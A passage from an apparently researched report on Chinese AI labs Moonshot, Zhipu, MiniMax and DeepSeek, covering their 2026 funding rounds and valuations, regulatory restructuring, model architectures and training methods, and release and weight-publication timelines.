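| May 2026 | $20 billion post-money | over $2 billion |
| July 2026 | $31.5 billion pre-money, $35 billion post-money | over $3.5 billion |
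| August to October 2026 | about $50 billion, pre-money when planned | not given |

红星资本局 lists Moonshot's $31.5 billion and $35 billion valuations as separate rounds in June and July, but they more likely come from the same round. DoNews' *月之暗面秘密递交港股A1上市申请* (2026), a machine-written news brief, says that Moonshot raised more than $3.5 billion in July at $35 billion post-money, which puts the pre-money valuation at about $31.5 billion. Moonshot may therefore have raised five rounds in 2026, not six.

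The total Moonshot has raised is also uncertain. China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) gives a figure of over $5.5 billion by early September, but the February 2024, May 2026 and July 2026 rounds alone add up to more than $6.5 billion. Either the July amount is too high or the total is out of date.

Demand for Kimi K3 helped Moonshot seek a $50 billion valuation in its pre-IPO round. A person familiar with the deal said investors became keener on the company after the model came out, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026). On 2 September Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, so its accounts will stay private until later in the process. The company declined to comment.

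By early October, Moonshot had completed the round at a valuation of about $50 billion and was aiming to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027, people familiar with the plan told Bloomberg. They said it might raise up to $5 billion, compared with the $3 billion reported a month earlier, and that the date could still change (凤凰网, *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市*, 2026). Moonshot had also considered a second listing in Shanghai. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) links that plan to the lab's need for cash and to the long queue of companies waiting to list in Hong Kong.

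Moonshot's $50 billion valuation now looks hard to defend. In September it was below Zhipu's market value of $66 billion, but by late November it was more than twice Zhipu's. Zhipu already had annualised revenue of $1.6 billion in August, while DoNews' *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元*, another machine-written brief, forecast that Moonshot would reach $1 billion by the end of the year. Moonshot's investors may be right that it will grow faster, but buyers in Hong Kong will be able to compare its valuation with Zhipu's lower one.

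### Why Moonshot had to move its parent company to China

Like many Chinese internet startups, Moonshot originally raised dollars by selling shares in a holding company outside mainland China. These holding companies are often registered in the Cayman Islands. Chinese law limits foreign ownership in parts of the internet business, so the holding company may control the Chinese operation through contracts instead of owning it. Lawyers call this structure a variable interest entity, or VIE. It gives foreign investors a share of the profits, but their rights depend on contracts that Beijing has tolerated but never fully endorsed.

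Since March 2023, any business based mostly in mainland China, even one with a foreign parent company, has had to register a planned overseas listing with the China Securities Regulatory Commission, the stock-market regulator. Hong Kong counts as overseas for this purpose. The regulator can consult other ministries and stop a listing on national security grounds.

Chinese regulators became stricter about offshore parent companies in 2026. MiniMax listed in January with a Cayman parent, but Moonshot had to replace its offshore parent with a mainland one to get approval, according to China Money Network. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* also attributes the change to new action by Chinese regulators. An AI lab that wants to list now seems to need a mainland parent, which lets the authorities directly supervise its shareholders and any sale of the business.

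Moonshot also sought state-backed investors in the hope of winning approval, according to an August Financial Times report cited in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (杨, 2026). The company's strategy doesn't show that regulators demand state shareholders. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, had already invested in May alongside Meituan and the private equity firm CPE.

The move took longer than planned. In July, *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise* (Dina, 2026) predicted that Moonshot would finish it by the end of the month, but DoNews reported on 10 September that it was still incomplete. Moving a parent company is slow because every foreign investor has to exchange its offshore shares for shares in the mainland company or sell them. Once the move is complete, funds that hold yuan can invest more easily, and a Shanghai listing becomes more practical.

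### DeepSeek's two rounds

DeepSeek, which had relied on founder Liang Wenfeng's trading firm for funding, raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in its first outside round. The Low Down dated the round to May 2026, but *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that it closed in mid-June. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (China Money Network, 2026) reported that China's national AI investment fund also took part, and gave a valuation between $52 billion and $59 billion. The $7 billion gap is close to the size of the round, so these may be the valuations before and after the new investment.

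The second round started in July with a target of 50 billion yuan. In October, Bloomberg's sources put it at 80 billion yuan ($12 billion) or more, and TMTPost gives a final size of about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion).

These press figures can be checked against the company register, which in November recorded that a partnership holding the new investors' money owned 17.265% of DeepSeek. If that stake cost 105.5 billion yuan, DeepSeek was worth about $91 billion post-money and $75 billion pre-money. In October, Reuters had reported a pre-money valuation of about $75 billion from its own sources, according to Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026). The reported deal size and valuation therefore fit the official record, which cannot be said of Moonshot's figures.

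The register also lists the 31 new investors, and 科创板日报's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) gives their shares of the partnership. Tencent and CATL have the largest, at 9.6% each. Tencent's share would have cost about 10 billion yuan but amounts to less than 2% of DeepSeek, so even the largest outside investors in this round bought little influence.

Liang controls the partnership through its managing partner. He accepts outside investors only as limited partners, who contribute money and share the returns but don't run the partnership. People close to the deal told 科创板日报 that DeepSeek rejected some would-be investors, gave out little information and left almost no room to negotiate. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through this kind of structure.

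DeepSeek has also hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, an exchange for technology companies. A CITIC Securities subsidiary holds 7.7% of the partnership, so the bank has its own reason to want a high price.

### American limits on investment

Since January 2025 a US Treasury rule has restricted American investment in Chinese AI. It bans Americans from most private investments in companies developing models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, or developing AI intended for military or mass-surveillance use. Investors must report deals involving models trained with more than 10^23 calculations, a threshold that any recent large language model exceeds. The rule generally exempts publicly traded shares, so an American fund can still buy Zhipu's shares in Hong Kong.

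The rule was not yet in effect during the 2024 rounds, so it did not directly cause the shortage of American investors in them. But President Biden had announced the policy in August 2023, which may have put some investors off. Sequoia had decided to separate from its Chinese arm two months before the announcement.

An effect is easier to see in who invested than in how much the labs raised. Chinese investors funded DeepSeek's second round, one of the largest private rounds any AI company has raised. Moonshot's valuation rose more than tenfold while it was preparing to give up the offshore company through which it had raised dollars. American money might have helped more in 2025, when Zhipu was raising a few hundred million yuan at a time from city funds.

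Peng noted that the United States issued its first fine under its outbound-investment rules in October 2026. The fine concerned a Chinese robotics AI deal, not one of the language-model startups. The lack of earlier fines could mean that investors obeyed the rules or that officials were slow to enforce them.

### Did the state build the group or follow private investors?

Zhipu is the best evidence that the state built these companies. It grew out of a public university, had state money by 2023, relied on city funds in 2025 and sold shares to government funds when it listed. StepFun is a similar case from late 2024 onwards.

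At the other leading labs, Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek, the state invested after private investors or, at DeepSeek, Liang himself had taken most of the early risk. Moonshot, backed by venture funds and Alibaba, was valued at $2.5 billion before any large state investor appeared among its reported backers, and its valuation had reached $18 billion before China Mobile invested. Alibaba and Tencent were among MiniMax's main early investors. DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026.

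In DeepSeek's second round, China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, a vehicle linked to the insurer China Life and two linked to the investment bank CICC contributed about a quarter of the partnership's money. The state controls each of these groups or is its main shareholder, but their combined stake in DeepSeek is only about 4%.

This count is rough, because state money can also reach a lab through a private fund. The venture firm Monolith, for example, raised money for its part of DeepSeek's round from 13 listed companies, including the bubble-tea chain Mixue and Zijin Mining, whose largest shareholder is a local government. State ownership also doesn't always mean state direction. State-owned China Mobile could want a stake in a lab simply because it sells computing services that run the lab's models.

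Private investors therefore funded most of the startups. Zhipu was a partial exception, and StepFun increasingly depended on funding from Shanghai. But the state's influence over the labs is much greater than its share of their capital. Moonshot, for example, had ample private money by the summer of 2026 but still had to restructure its ownership before it could list.

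## What the labs' technical reports show: how GLM, Kimi and MiniMax models are built

Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax all build transformers, the type of neural network behind almost every large language model. A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which the token takes in information from other tokens in the text, and a second step that processes the token by itself. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts are in the second step. The labs differ mainly in how they handle attention and how they train their models.

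| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | 130 billion | full |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | full |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | sparse |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | full |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | linear in 69 layers, full in 24 |
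| MiniMax-Text-01 and M1 | January and June 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | linear in seven of every eight layers |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | full |
| MiniMax-M3 | by June 2026 | about 428 billion | about 23 billion | sparse |
| MiniMax-M4 | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | sparse |

### Why long texts are expensive

For each token, the attention step calculates a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It multiplies the token's query by the key of every earlier token, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score for each. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the token receives an average of those tokens' values, weighted by their shares. In "the engineer restarted the server because it had frozen", a good model gives "server" a large share when processing "it".

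With full attention, the tenth token needs ten comparisons (including one with itself) and the thousandth needs a thousand. A text of N tokens therefore needs N × (N + 1) / 2 comparisons, or about half of N squared. A text ten times longer needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. This matters a great deal for coding agents, which may have to keep hundreds of thousands of tokens of code and test results in context.

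Sparse attention limits how many earlier tokens each token can draw on. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at 2,048 tokens.

| Length of text | Comparisons with full attention | Comparisons with a limit of 2,048 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.5 million | 0.5 million | none |
| 10,000 tokens | 50 million | 18 million | 2.7-fold |
| 100,000 tokens | 5 billion | 203 million | 25-fold |
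| 1,000,000 tokens | 500 billion | 2 billion | 244-fold |

The last column leaves out the computation needed to choose the 2,048 tokens. In MiniMax's method, a small add-on called the index branch gives every earlier token a rough score, divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and keeps the 16 best blocks. Scoring takes little computation, but it covers the whole text, so the amount also grows with the square of the length.

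Lai and colleagues give formulas for the number of calculations in full and sparse attention. Full attention takes 2 × H × d × N², where H is the number of attention "heads" working in parallel, d is the length of each query and N is the number of tokens. Sparse attention takes G × e × N² to choose blocks plus 4 × H × d × N × 2,048 for the attention itself, where G is the number of groups of heads that share a choice and e is the length of the lists used for scoring. Their test model had 64 heads in four groups, with queries of 128 numbers. If e is also 128, which reproduces their published result, choosing blocks takes 1/32 as many calculations as full attention at any length, so the total reduction can never exceed 32-fold. At a million tokens the reduction is 28.4-fold, and choosing blocks makes up almost 90% of the remaining work.

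Linear attention reduces computation in a different way. The model keeps a fixed-size table of numbers and updates it after each token, so the millionth token takes no more computation than the tenth. Sun writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that, in theory, this starts to take less computation than full attention at a few thousand tokens. If the two methods are equal at 4,000 tokens, each update takes as much computation as 2,000 comparisons, and a million-token text takes the equivalent of 2 billion comparisons instead of 500 billion. But a fixed-size table can't hold everything, so the model may lose an exact detail, such as a variable name it read 300,000 tokens earlier.

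### GLM: from filling in blanks to coding agents

GLM stands for General Language Model, a design that researchers at Tsinghua University proposed in 2021. At the time, there were two main types of language model. Google's BERT learned to predict hidden words from the text on both sides of them, which made it good at analysing text but poorly suited to writing it. OpenAI's GPT models learned to predict the next token, so they wrote well but could use only the text that came before it.

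GLM combined the two approaches. The researchers cut several spans out of a passage and left a marker in each gap. The model could read the remaining text in both directions, then wrote the missing spans one token at a time. Given "the bridge closed in March ___ and reopened in June", it might write "for repairs", using the words after the gap, which a GPT model would not have seen yet. When the gap is long and comes at the end, the exercise becomes ordinary text generation. GLM-130B learned this way from about 400 billion tokens of English and Chinese.

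Zhipu later switched to ordinary next-token prediction but kept the GLM name. GLM-4.5 was trained on 23 trillion tokens, almost 60 times as many as GLM-130B. Zhipu's main design choice was to make the model deeper, with more layers than DeepSeek-V3 and fewer experts in each, because deeper models had reasoned better in its experiments. After pre-training, Zhipu trained separate specialists in reasoning, agent tasks and general chat, and used their answers to train a single model that could do all three.

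GLM-5 has about twice as many total parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, according to Zhipu's report *GLM-5* (2026). Zhipu partly reversed its preference for depth, cutting the number of layers to 80 and using 256 experts. Chips that hold different experts have to exchange data at each layer, so using fewer layers reduces the time they spend waiting for data.

The main change was to attention, where Zhipu adopted DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), in which a small indexer picks out the earlier tokens that matter. Zhipu first trained GLM-5 with full attention. It then trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to recognise the tokens that the full model relied on, and used another 20 billion tokens to adapt the whole model. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens to make the same change to its own model. A lab can therefore add another lab's attention method to an almost finished model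 with very little extra training.

Zhipu estimates that DSA reduces attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. It calls the method "lossless by construction", which is too strong, since the indexer can overlook a token that full attention would have used. DSA still did well in Zhipu's own tests on texts of 128,000 tokens. The version with DSA tied with full attention on one task, did better on two, and scored 63.0 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different places, compared with 66.3 for full attention.

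GLM-5's post-training was mostly for long programming tasks. Reinforcement learning is slow for such tasks because one attempt may take a few minutes and another several hours, and a simple training system waits for the slowest attempt before it updates the model. In Zhipu's system, some chips keep producing attempts while others update the weights. But some attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, and Zhipu developed new training algorithms to cope with this. It trained GLM-5 first on reasoning, then on agent tasks and finally on general use, and at each stage used earlier versions as teachers so that the model wouldn't forget what it had learned.

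### Kimi: long reasoning and a more stable optimiser

Moonshot trained k1.5, its January 2025 model, with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The model wrote out its reasoning, up to 128,000 tokens, and got a reward if the final answer was right. Given enough room, it learned to check its work and try another approach. Moonshot did this without a program to search through possible next steps or a second model to grade each one, although many researchers at the time expected such additions to be necessary.

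One very long answer could hold up a whole batch, so Moonshot saved unfinished attempts and continued them in the next round instead of starting again. It also penalised unnecessary length, because otherwise the model kept writing more. Moonshot didn't publish k1.5's size or weights.

Good text is limited, so Moonshot wanted Kimi K2 to learn more from each token during pre-training, as its report *Kimi K2* (2025) explains. It pursued this partly through a better optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately. Muon, which independent researchers developed on small models in 2024, treats a layer's weights as one grid and evens out each update so that a few strong patterns don't dominate it. Moonshot's earlier experiments had suggested that Muon needed about half as much computing as AdamW to reach the same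 result.

But Muon made large models unstable, because attention scores could grow out of control. Softmax weights tokens by the exponentials of their scores, so if two earlier tokens have scores of 12 and 10, the first gets about seven times as much weight as the second. If both scores grow fiftyfold, to 600 and 500, the ratio is more than 10^43 to one. The model can then hardly learn from any token except the one with the highest score, and a tiny change in the model's parameters may suddenly give a different token the highest score. The training error can jump, which engineers call a loss spike, and the lab may have to go back to a saved copy of the model and repeat days of work.

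In a trial on a smaller model, Moonshot saw attention scores above 1,000. To limit them, it used QK-clip, which checks each head's highest score after every update. If the score is above 100, QK-clip shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. For a score of 400, it halves both, which reduces the score to 100 because the score is the product of queries and keys. It leaves other heads unchanged. Moonshot called the combination of QK-clip and the Muon optimizer MuonClip, and used it to train K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, according to *Kimi K2*.

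Zhipu controlled Muon another way, by evening out the updates for each attention head separately rather than for all of a layer's heads together. It called this method Muon Split. Attention scores stayed stable during GLM-5's training without any clipping. In July 2026, Moonshot announced that K3 used "Per-Head Muon", which sounds very similar. In the launch post on its product site, Kimi (2026), Moonshot doesn't say where the idea came from, so it may have taken it from Zhipu's report five months earlier or reached it independently.

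After pre-training, Moonshot taught K2 to use software tools, partly on many synthetic tasks it had generated. It trained the next version, K2.5, on text and images together. K2.5 could also divide a job among several copies of itself working in parallel, which *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls Agent Swarm.

K3 is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It has 896 experts but uses only 16 for each token, so about 4% of its parameters are active at a time. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from the published configuration file that 69 of K3's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), Moonshot's version of linear attention, and the other 24 use full attention. The linear layers handle most of the text with less computation, while the full-attention layers can still look up exact details.

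KDA is designed to make the best use of its fixed table. Before it stores something new, it checks what the table already holds under a similar key and writes only the difference, so new information replaces old information instead of being added to it. The model also learns how quickly to let different parts of the table fade. Moonshot tested this design in 2025 on Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of that model.

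Scaling it up required a seemingly minor correction. Part of the KDA calculation divides by how much information remains after fading. When very little remains, the result is too large for the compact number formats that chips process fastest, so Kimi Linear had to do some of the work with a slower method. K3 limits how fast information can fade, which keeps the numbers in range. In *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, a set of study notes on Moonshot's report, Diogenes credits this change with a tenfold improvement in how well the chips are used.

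K3's other new feature, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, whereas an ordinary transformer adds them all up. Raschka reports that it adds about 4% to the cost of training and improves results slightly but consistently.

Moonshot says K3 gets about 2.5 times as much improvement from a given amount of computing as K2 did. That figure also reflects better data and training methods, so it doesn't show how much the new attention contributed. In November 2026, K3.1 Pro replaced all 24 full-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention.

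### MiniMax: away from full attention, back again, and away once more

MiniMax was the first of the three labs to build a very large model mainly on linear attention. MiniMax-Text-01, the language model in its MiniMax-01 family, used a fast form of it called lightning attention in seven of every eight layers and full attention in the eighth. MiniMax trained it on about 11 trillion tokens. M1 added reasoning to the same design and could take in a million tokens at a time, according to InfoQ's *MiniMax Releases M1* (2025).

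Efficient attention is useful for reasoning models because they generate so many tokens. M1 needed about a quarter of the computing that DeepSeek's R1 did to generate 100,000 tokens. MiniMax also developed a reinforcement-learning method called CISPO for M1. Common methods ignore a token in an update if its probability has changed too much. MiniMax found that the ignored tokens were often words like "however" and "wait", which models use when they start to correct themselves. CISPO limits the influence of such tokens, but the model still learns from them.

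Four months later MiniMax went back to full attention for M2. Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained that a mixture of lightning and full attention had done as well as full attention alone on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale the mixed model was clearly worse at problems that require several linked steps. MiniMax devised new tests for this weakness and improved the model until it passed them, but Sun did not trust the result, because no one knew whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model.

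The software for linear attention was also immature when Sun described these obstacles in October 2025. It was more sensitive to rounding errors and worked poorly with prefix caching, in which a server saves its work on the beginning of a conversation and reuses it for the next message. Without caching, a model whose attention needs little computation may still be expensive to run. Moonshot later had to address both problems for K3. Its limit on fading helped with the rounding errors, and it wrote and publicly released new caching software for KDA.

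MiniMax also tried sliding windows, which limit some layers to the most recent part of the text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that they did not affect general knowledge but lowered the score on one test of finding common words in 128,000 tokens from 90 to 72. Zhipu found the same weakness when it retrained a nine-billion-parameter model with sliding windows in every other layer. The model lost 30 points at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a long-text test. These results are strong evidence against simple sliding windows, but little evidence about lightning attention, which can carry information from any distance.

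M2 was small for its time, using only 9.8 billion parameters per token, but it was trained on 29.2 trillion tokens, almost twice as many as K2. Using so few parameters per token partly made up for the computing demands of full attention.

It also used many small experts instead of a few large ones. MiniMax tested this on two models of equal size, one with 32 experts that used two per token and one with 128 that used eight. Both used one sixteenth of their experts for each token, but there are 496 ways to choose two experts out of 32 and more than a trillion ways to choose eight out of 128. The second model could therefore match its experts to each token much more precisely, and it scored 24.1 on a mathematics test, compared with 19.6 for the first.

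*The MiniMax-M2 Series* also explains how MiniMax produces training tasks for coding agents. The lab collected changes that programmers had made to public projects on GitHub, and used an AI agent to rebuild each project so it would run. For a bug fix, the lab looked for tests that failed before the programmer's change and passed afterwards. The model then had to fix the bug itself. It earned a reward only if those tests passed and it hadn't broken any that passed before. A computer can check thousands of such attempts without human help, which is one reason all three labs' models have improved so quickly at programming.

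MiniMax had not said that more efficient attention had failed, as tscholak argued in *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025), although many readers took M2 as proof that it had. By June 2026, MiniMax had released M3 with the sparse attention described by Lai and colleagues. This differs from the method it had abandoned. A sparse model keeps an exact record of the whole text and can look up any part of it, whereas lightning attention compresses the record and sliding windows exclude most of it.

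Lai and colleagues compared sparse and full attention on models with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. The results were close on most tests, though the researchers acknowledge that a gap remains in finding details in long texts. The test models were about a quarter the size of M3. By Sun's reasoning, the comparison can't establish whether sparse attention performs as well as full attention, because the faults of lightning attention also appeared only at a larger scale. Unlike M2, M3 learned from text, images and video from the start of its training.

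M4, which MiniMax announced on 3 December 2026, has more than six times as many parameters as M3 and uses a new version of sparse attention in all 68 layers, designed mainly to save memory. While writing, a model keeps a record of earlier tokens in the chip's fast memory, which is scarce and expensive. M4 needs a quarter as much space per token for this record as its predecessor, and it moves most of the record to solid-state drives, like those in laptops. These drives are much slower, so M4 predicts two layers ahead which blocks of the record it will need and loads them while the chip is busy with earlier layers.

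MiniMax says that the new attention lets M4 read text 4.5 times as fast and write it eight times as fast. *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave a much bigger figure, a 55-fold gain in overall efficiency in two months. He must have included other improvements or measured something different. He also said that only about 0.2% of the data enters the calculation, which matches a limit of about 2,000 tokens in a text of one million. The share would be higher in shorter texts.

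MiniMax used the equivalent of 20% of M4's pre-training compute for reinforcement learning. It trained specialist models in 28 fields and merged them into one. Outsiders can't yet examine the weights, which MiniMax plans to publish some weeks after the launch, as reported in ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

### What the labs took from one another and from DeepSeek

| Idea | Where it began | Models that use it |
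|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention (a compressed record of earlier tokens) | DeepSeek-V2 | Kimi K2, Kimi K3, GLM-5 |
| Many small experts | DeepSeek | Kimi K2, MiniMax-M2 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek | GLM-5, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Predicting several tokens at once | researchers at Meta, then DeepSeek-V3 | GLM-5, MiniMax-M2 |
| Muon | independent researchers, then Moonshot at large scale | Kimi K2, GLM-4.5, GLM-5 |
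| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot, building on earlier linear attention | Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| LatentMoE (experts that work on compressed data) | Nvidia | Kimi K3 |
| Lightning attention | academic researchers | MiniMax-Text-01, MiniMax-M1 |

The labs borrowed more from DeepSeek than from any other source. K2 copies its design most closely, and *Kimi K2* describes the architecture as similar to DeepSeek-V3's. Moonshot used more experts and half as many attention heads. Like 01.AI, which used Llama's architecture, Moonshot borrowed the design but not the trained model. It trained K2 from scratch with its own optimiser.

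The labs often improved the techniques they borrowed. DeepSeek trained its V3 model to predict one extra token. A model can use such predictions as a draft and check them in a single pass, which is faster than generating one token at a time. But DeepSeek then used the same component to predict two extra tokens, and the second prediction was less reliable because the component had been trained to predict only one. Zhipu trained GLM-5 to predict three, using a shared set of parameters. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5 produced an average of 2.76 usable tokens per pass, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

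Ideas also moved between the startups. GLM-5.3-Flash, which Zhipu released in August 2026, combines Moonshot's KDA with DeepSeek's sparse attention and a DeepSeek method for connecting layers, according to Raschka. Moonshot, which invented KDA, did not combine it with DeepSeek's sparse attention until K3.1 Pro in November, more than two months later.

MiniMax's sparse attention is more original. Lai and colleagues compare it with two earlier methods from DeepSeek and one from Moonshot, called MoBA. DeepSeek's DSA selects individual tokens and uses the same selection for all heads, while MiniMax's method selects whole blocks, which chips can read more efficiently, and makes a separate selection for each group of heads.

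In post-training, all three labs now train specialist models and combine them into one. GLM-4.5 was built from three specialists, Kimi K3 from nine and MiniMax M4 from 28. The labs may have arrived at this method independently, because it is hard to teach one model programming, mathematics and office work all at once.

### What the reports leave out

The reports describe training data in general terms. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists web pages, academic literature, books, code and question-and-answer material, but doesn't name the books or websites. It says that MiniMax used a higher proportion of code and mathematics than the web contains. *GLM-5* explains in some detail how Zhipu filtered its data, including a classifier that looks for rare facts on otherwise mediocre pages, and reports 28% more unique code than before. A competitor could use this description to imitate the filter but not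 to rebuild the collection, and an author could not tell from it whether Zhipu had used a particular book.

Labs also publish less at launch than they do later. When Moonshot announced K3, it withheld the active parameter count and the training data and methods, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot published the active count eleven days later in its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Lai and colleagues describe the attention method that M3 uses, but they ran their experiments on the smaller test models, so the paper doesn't explain how MiniMax trained M3. MiniMax has also said that it can now expand its training data to around 100 trillion tokens, but that figure refers to the data it has available, not the data it used to train M3.

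Some reports admit failures. MiniMax published its poor results with sliding windows, and Sun described a failed attempt to convert a finished model. But the labs choose which failures to describe, and these two helped explain a decision that customers were already questioning. These accounts don't show how many other experiments were abandoned or what they cost.

A standard rule estimates the number of calculations in a final training run from published figures, by multiplying the active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. It gives about 1.7 × 10^24 calculations for M2, 3.0 × 10^24 for K2 and 6.8 × 10^24 for GLM-5. The same rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, whose training DeepSeek said cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. At the same cost per calculation, pre-training GLM-5 would have cost about $12 million, or 84 million yuan.

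Zhipu spent at least 1.8 billion yuan on research in 2025, excluding pay. Even if the estimate for GLM-5's final training run is too low by half, that run accounts for less than a tenth of the spending. The rest went on reinforcement learning, smaller models, experiments and failed attempts, but the reports give few figures for these. MiniMax, unusually, discloses that reinforcement learning and evaluation take up 30% to 40% of its research computing.

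The same rule suggests that K3's pre-training took about 9.7 × 10^24 calculations if Moonshot used only as many tokens as it did for K2. That is just under 10^25, the threshold above which the US Treasury bans most private American investment. Training on about 16 trillion tokens would have crossed it, and reinforcement learning would add to the total.

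## What release dates show: how often the labs publish models

In 2026 Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax each released five versions of their main language model, or about one every two months. Most were further-trained versions of a model the lab already had.

The table lists new versions of each lab's main language model by public launch date. It leaves out image, speech and music models, previews, anonymous tests, and smaller or faster editions of a current flagship. It therefore omits GLM-5.3-Flash, which has less than half as many parameters as GLM-5.3, but includes MiniMax's M3.1 Flash, which is as large as M3 despite its name. The table dates GLM-5.4 from the day Zhipu opened it to subscribers, with wider access to follow.

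Many of the dates come from the labs' own lists: Zhipu's *New Released*, MiniMax's *Models* and Moonshot AI's *New Feature Release Log*. MiniMax's list omits M1. Zhipu's begins in July 2025 and dates GLM-5.3 four days after its announcement. The entries for 2024 are incomplete, so the calculations of time between releases start in 2025.

| Launch | Lab | Model | Weights | Days since the lab's last release |
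|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 2024 | MiniMax | abab 6.5 | closed | |
| August 2024 | Zhipu | GLM-4-Plus | closed | |
| November 2024 | Moonshot | K0-math | closed | |
| 15 January 2025 | MiniMax | MiniMax-Text-01 | at launch | |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K1.5 | closed | |
| about 16 June 2025 | MiniMax | M1 | at launch | 152 |
| 11 July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 | at launch | 172 |
| 28 July 2025 | Zhipu | GLM-4.5 | at launch | |
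| 5 September 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2-0905 | at launch | 56 |
| 30 September 2025 | Zhipu | GLM-4.6 | at launch | 64 |
| 27 October 2025 | MiniMax | M2 | at launch | 133 |
| 6 November 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 Thinking | at launch | 62 |
| 22 December 2025 | Zhipu | GLM-4.7 | at launch | 83 |
| 22 December 2025 | MiniMax | M2.1 | at launch | 56 |
| 27 January 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | at launch | 82 |
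| 12 February 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5 | at launch | 52 |
| 12 February 2026 | MiniMax | M2.5 | at launch | 52 |
| 18 March 2026 | MiniMax | M2.7 | 24 days later | 34 |
| 7 April 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5.1 | at launch | 54 |
| 20 April 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | at launch | 83 |
| 1 June 2026 | MiniMax | M3 | open, day unclear | 75 |
| about 15 June 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K2.7 Code | at launch | 56 |
| 16 June 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | open, day unclear | 70 |
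| 16 July 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 11 days later | 31 |
| 14 August 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5.3 | by September | 59 |
| 19 October 2026 | MiniMax | M3.1 Flash | 4 days later | 140 |
| 23 October 2026 | Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 12 days later | 99 |
| 23 November 2026 | Zhipu | GLM-5.4 | promised | 101 |
| 3 December 2026 | MiniMax | M4 | promised | 45 |

"At launch" means on the same day or within a few days.

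### The wait for the weights

From mid-2025 until February 2026, the three labs normally published a model's weights when they launched it. MiniMax was the first to wait longer. It launched M2.7 on 18 March, and NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* dates the release of the weights to 11 April. Moonshot put up a countdown page for Kimi K3 on Hugging Face and published the weights on 27 July, 11 days after announcing the model. When K3.1 Pro reached the API in October, Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November, as Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) notes. They were out by the next day, when TechNode published *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

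Safety is one reason labs delay releases. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. For GLM-5.4, the company planned to open the API only after a safety assessment and publish the weights later, the business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported in *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026).

A delay also helps the lab commercially by postponing the kind of competition from other hosts that Zhipu faced with GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax was the only supplier of M2.7 for 24 days, almost a third of the 75 days before M3 replaced it, and these dates are consistent with both motives.

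### Median intervals, and a comparison with OpenAI and Alibaba

The next table gives the median number of days between releases, with the number of intervals in brackets. Each interval belongs to the year it ended.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 74 (2, from July) | 59 (5) |
| Moonshot | 62 (3) | 82 (5) |
| MiniMax | 133 (3) | 52 (5) |
| All three labs | 74 (8) | 59 (15) |
| OpenAI | 72 (4) | |
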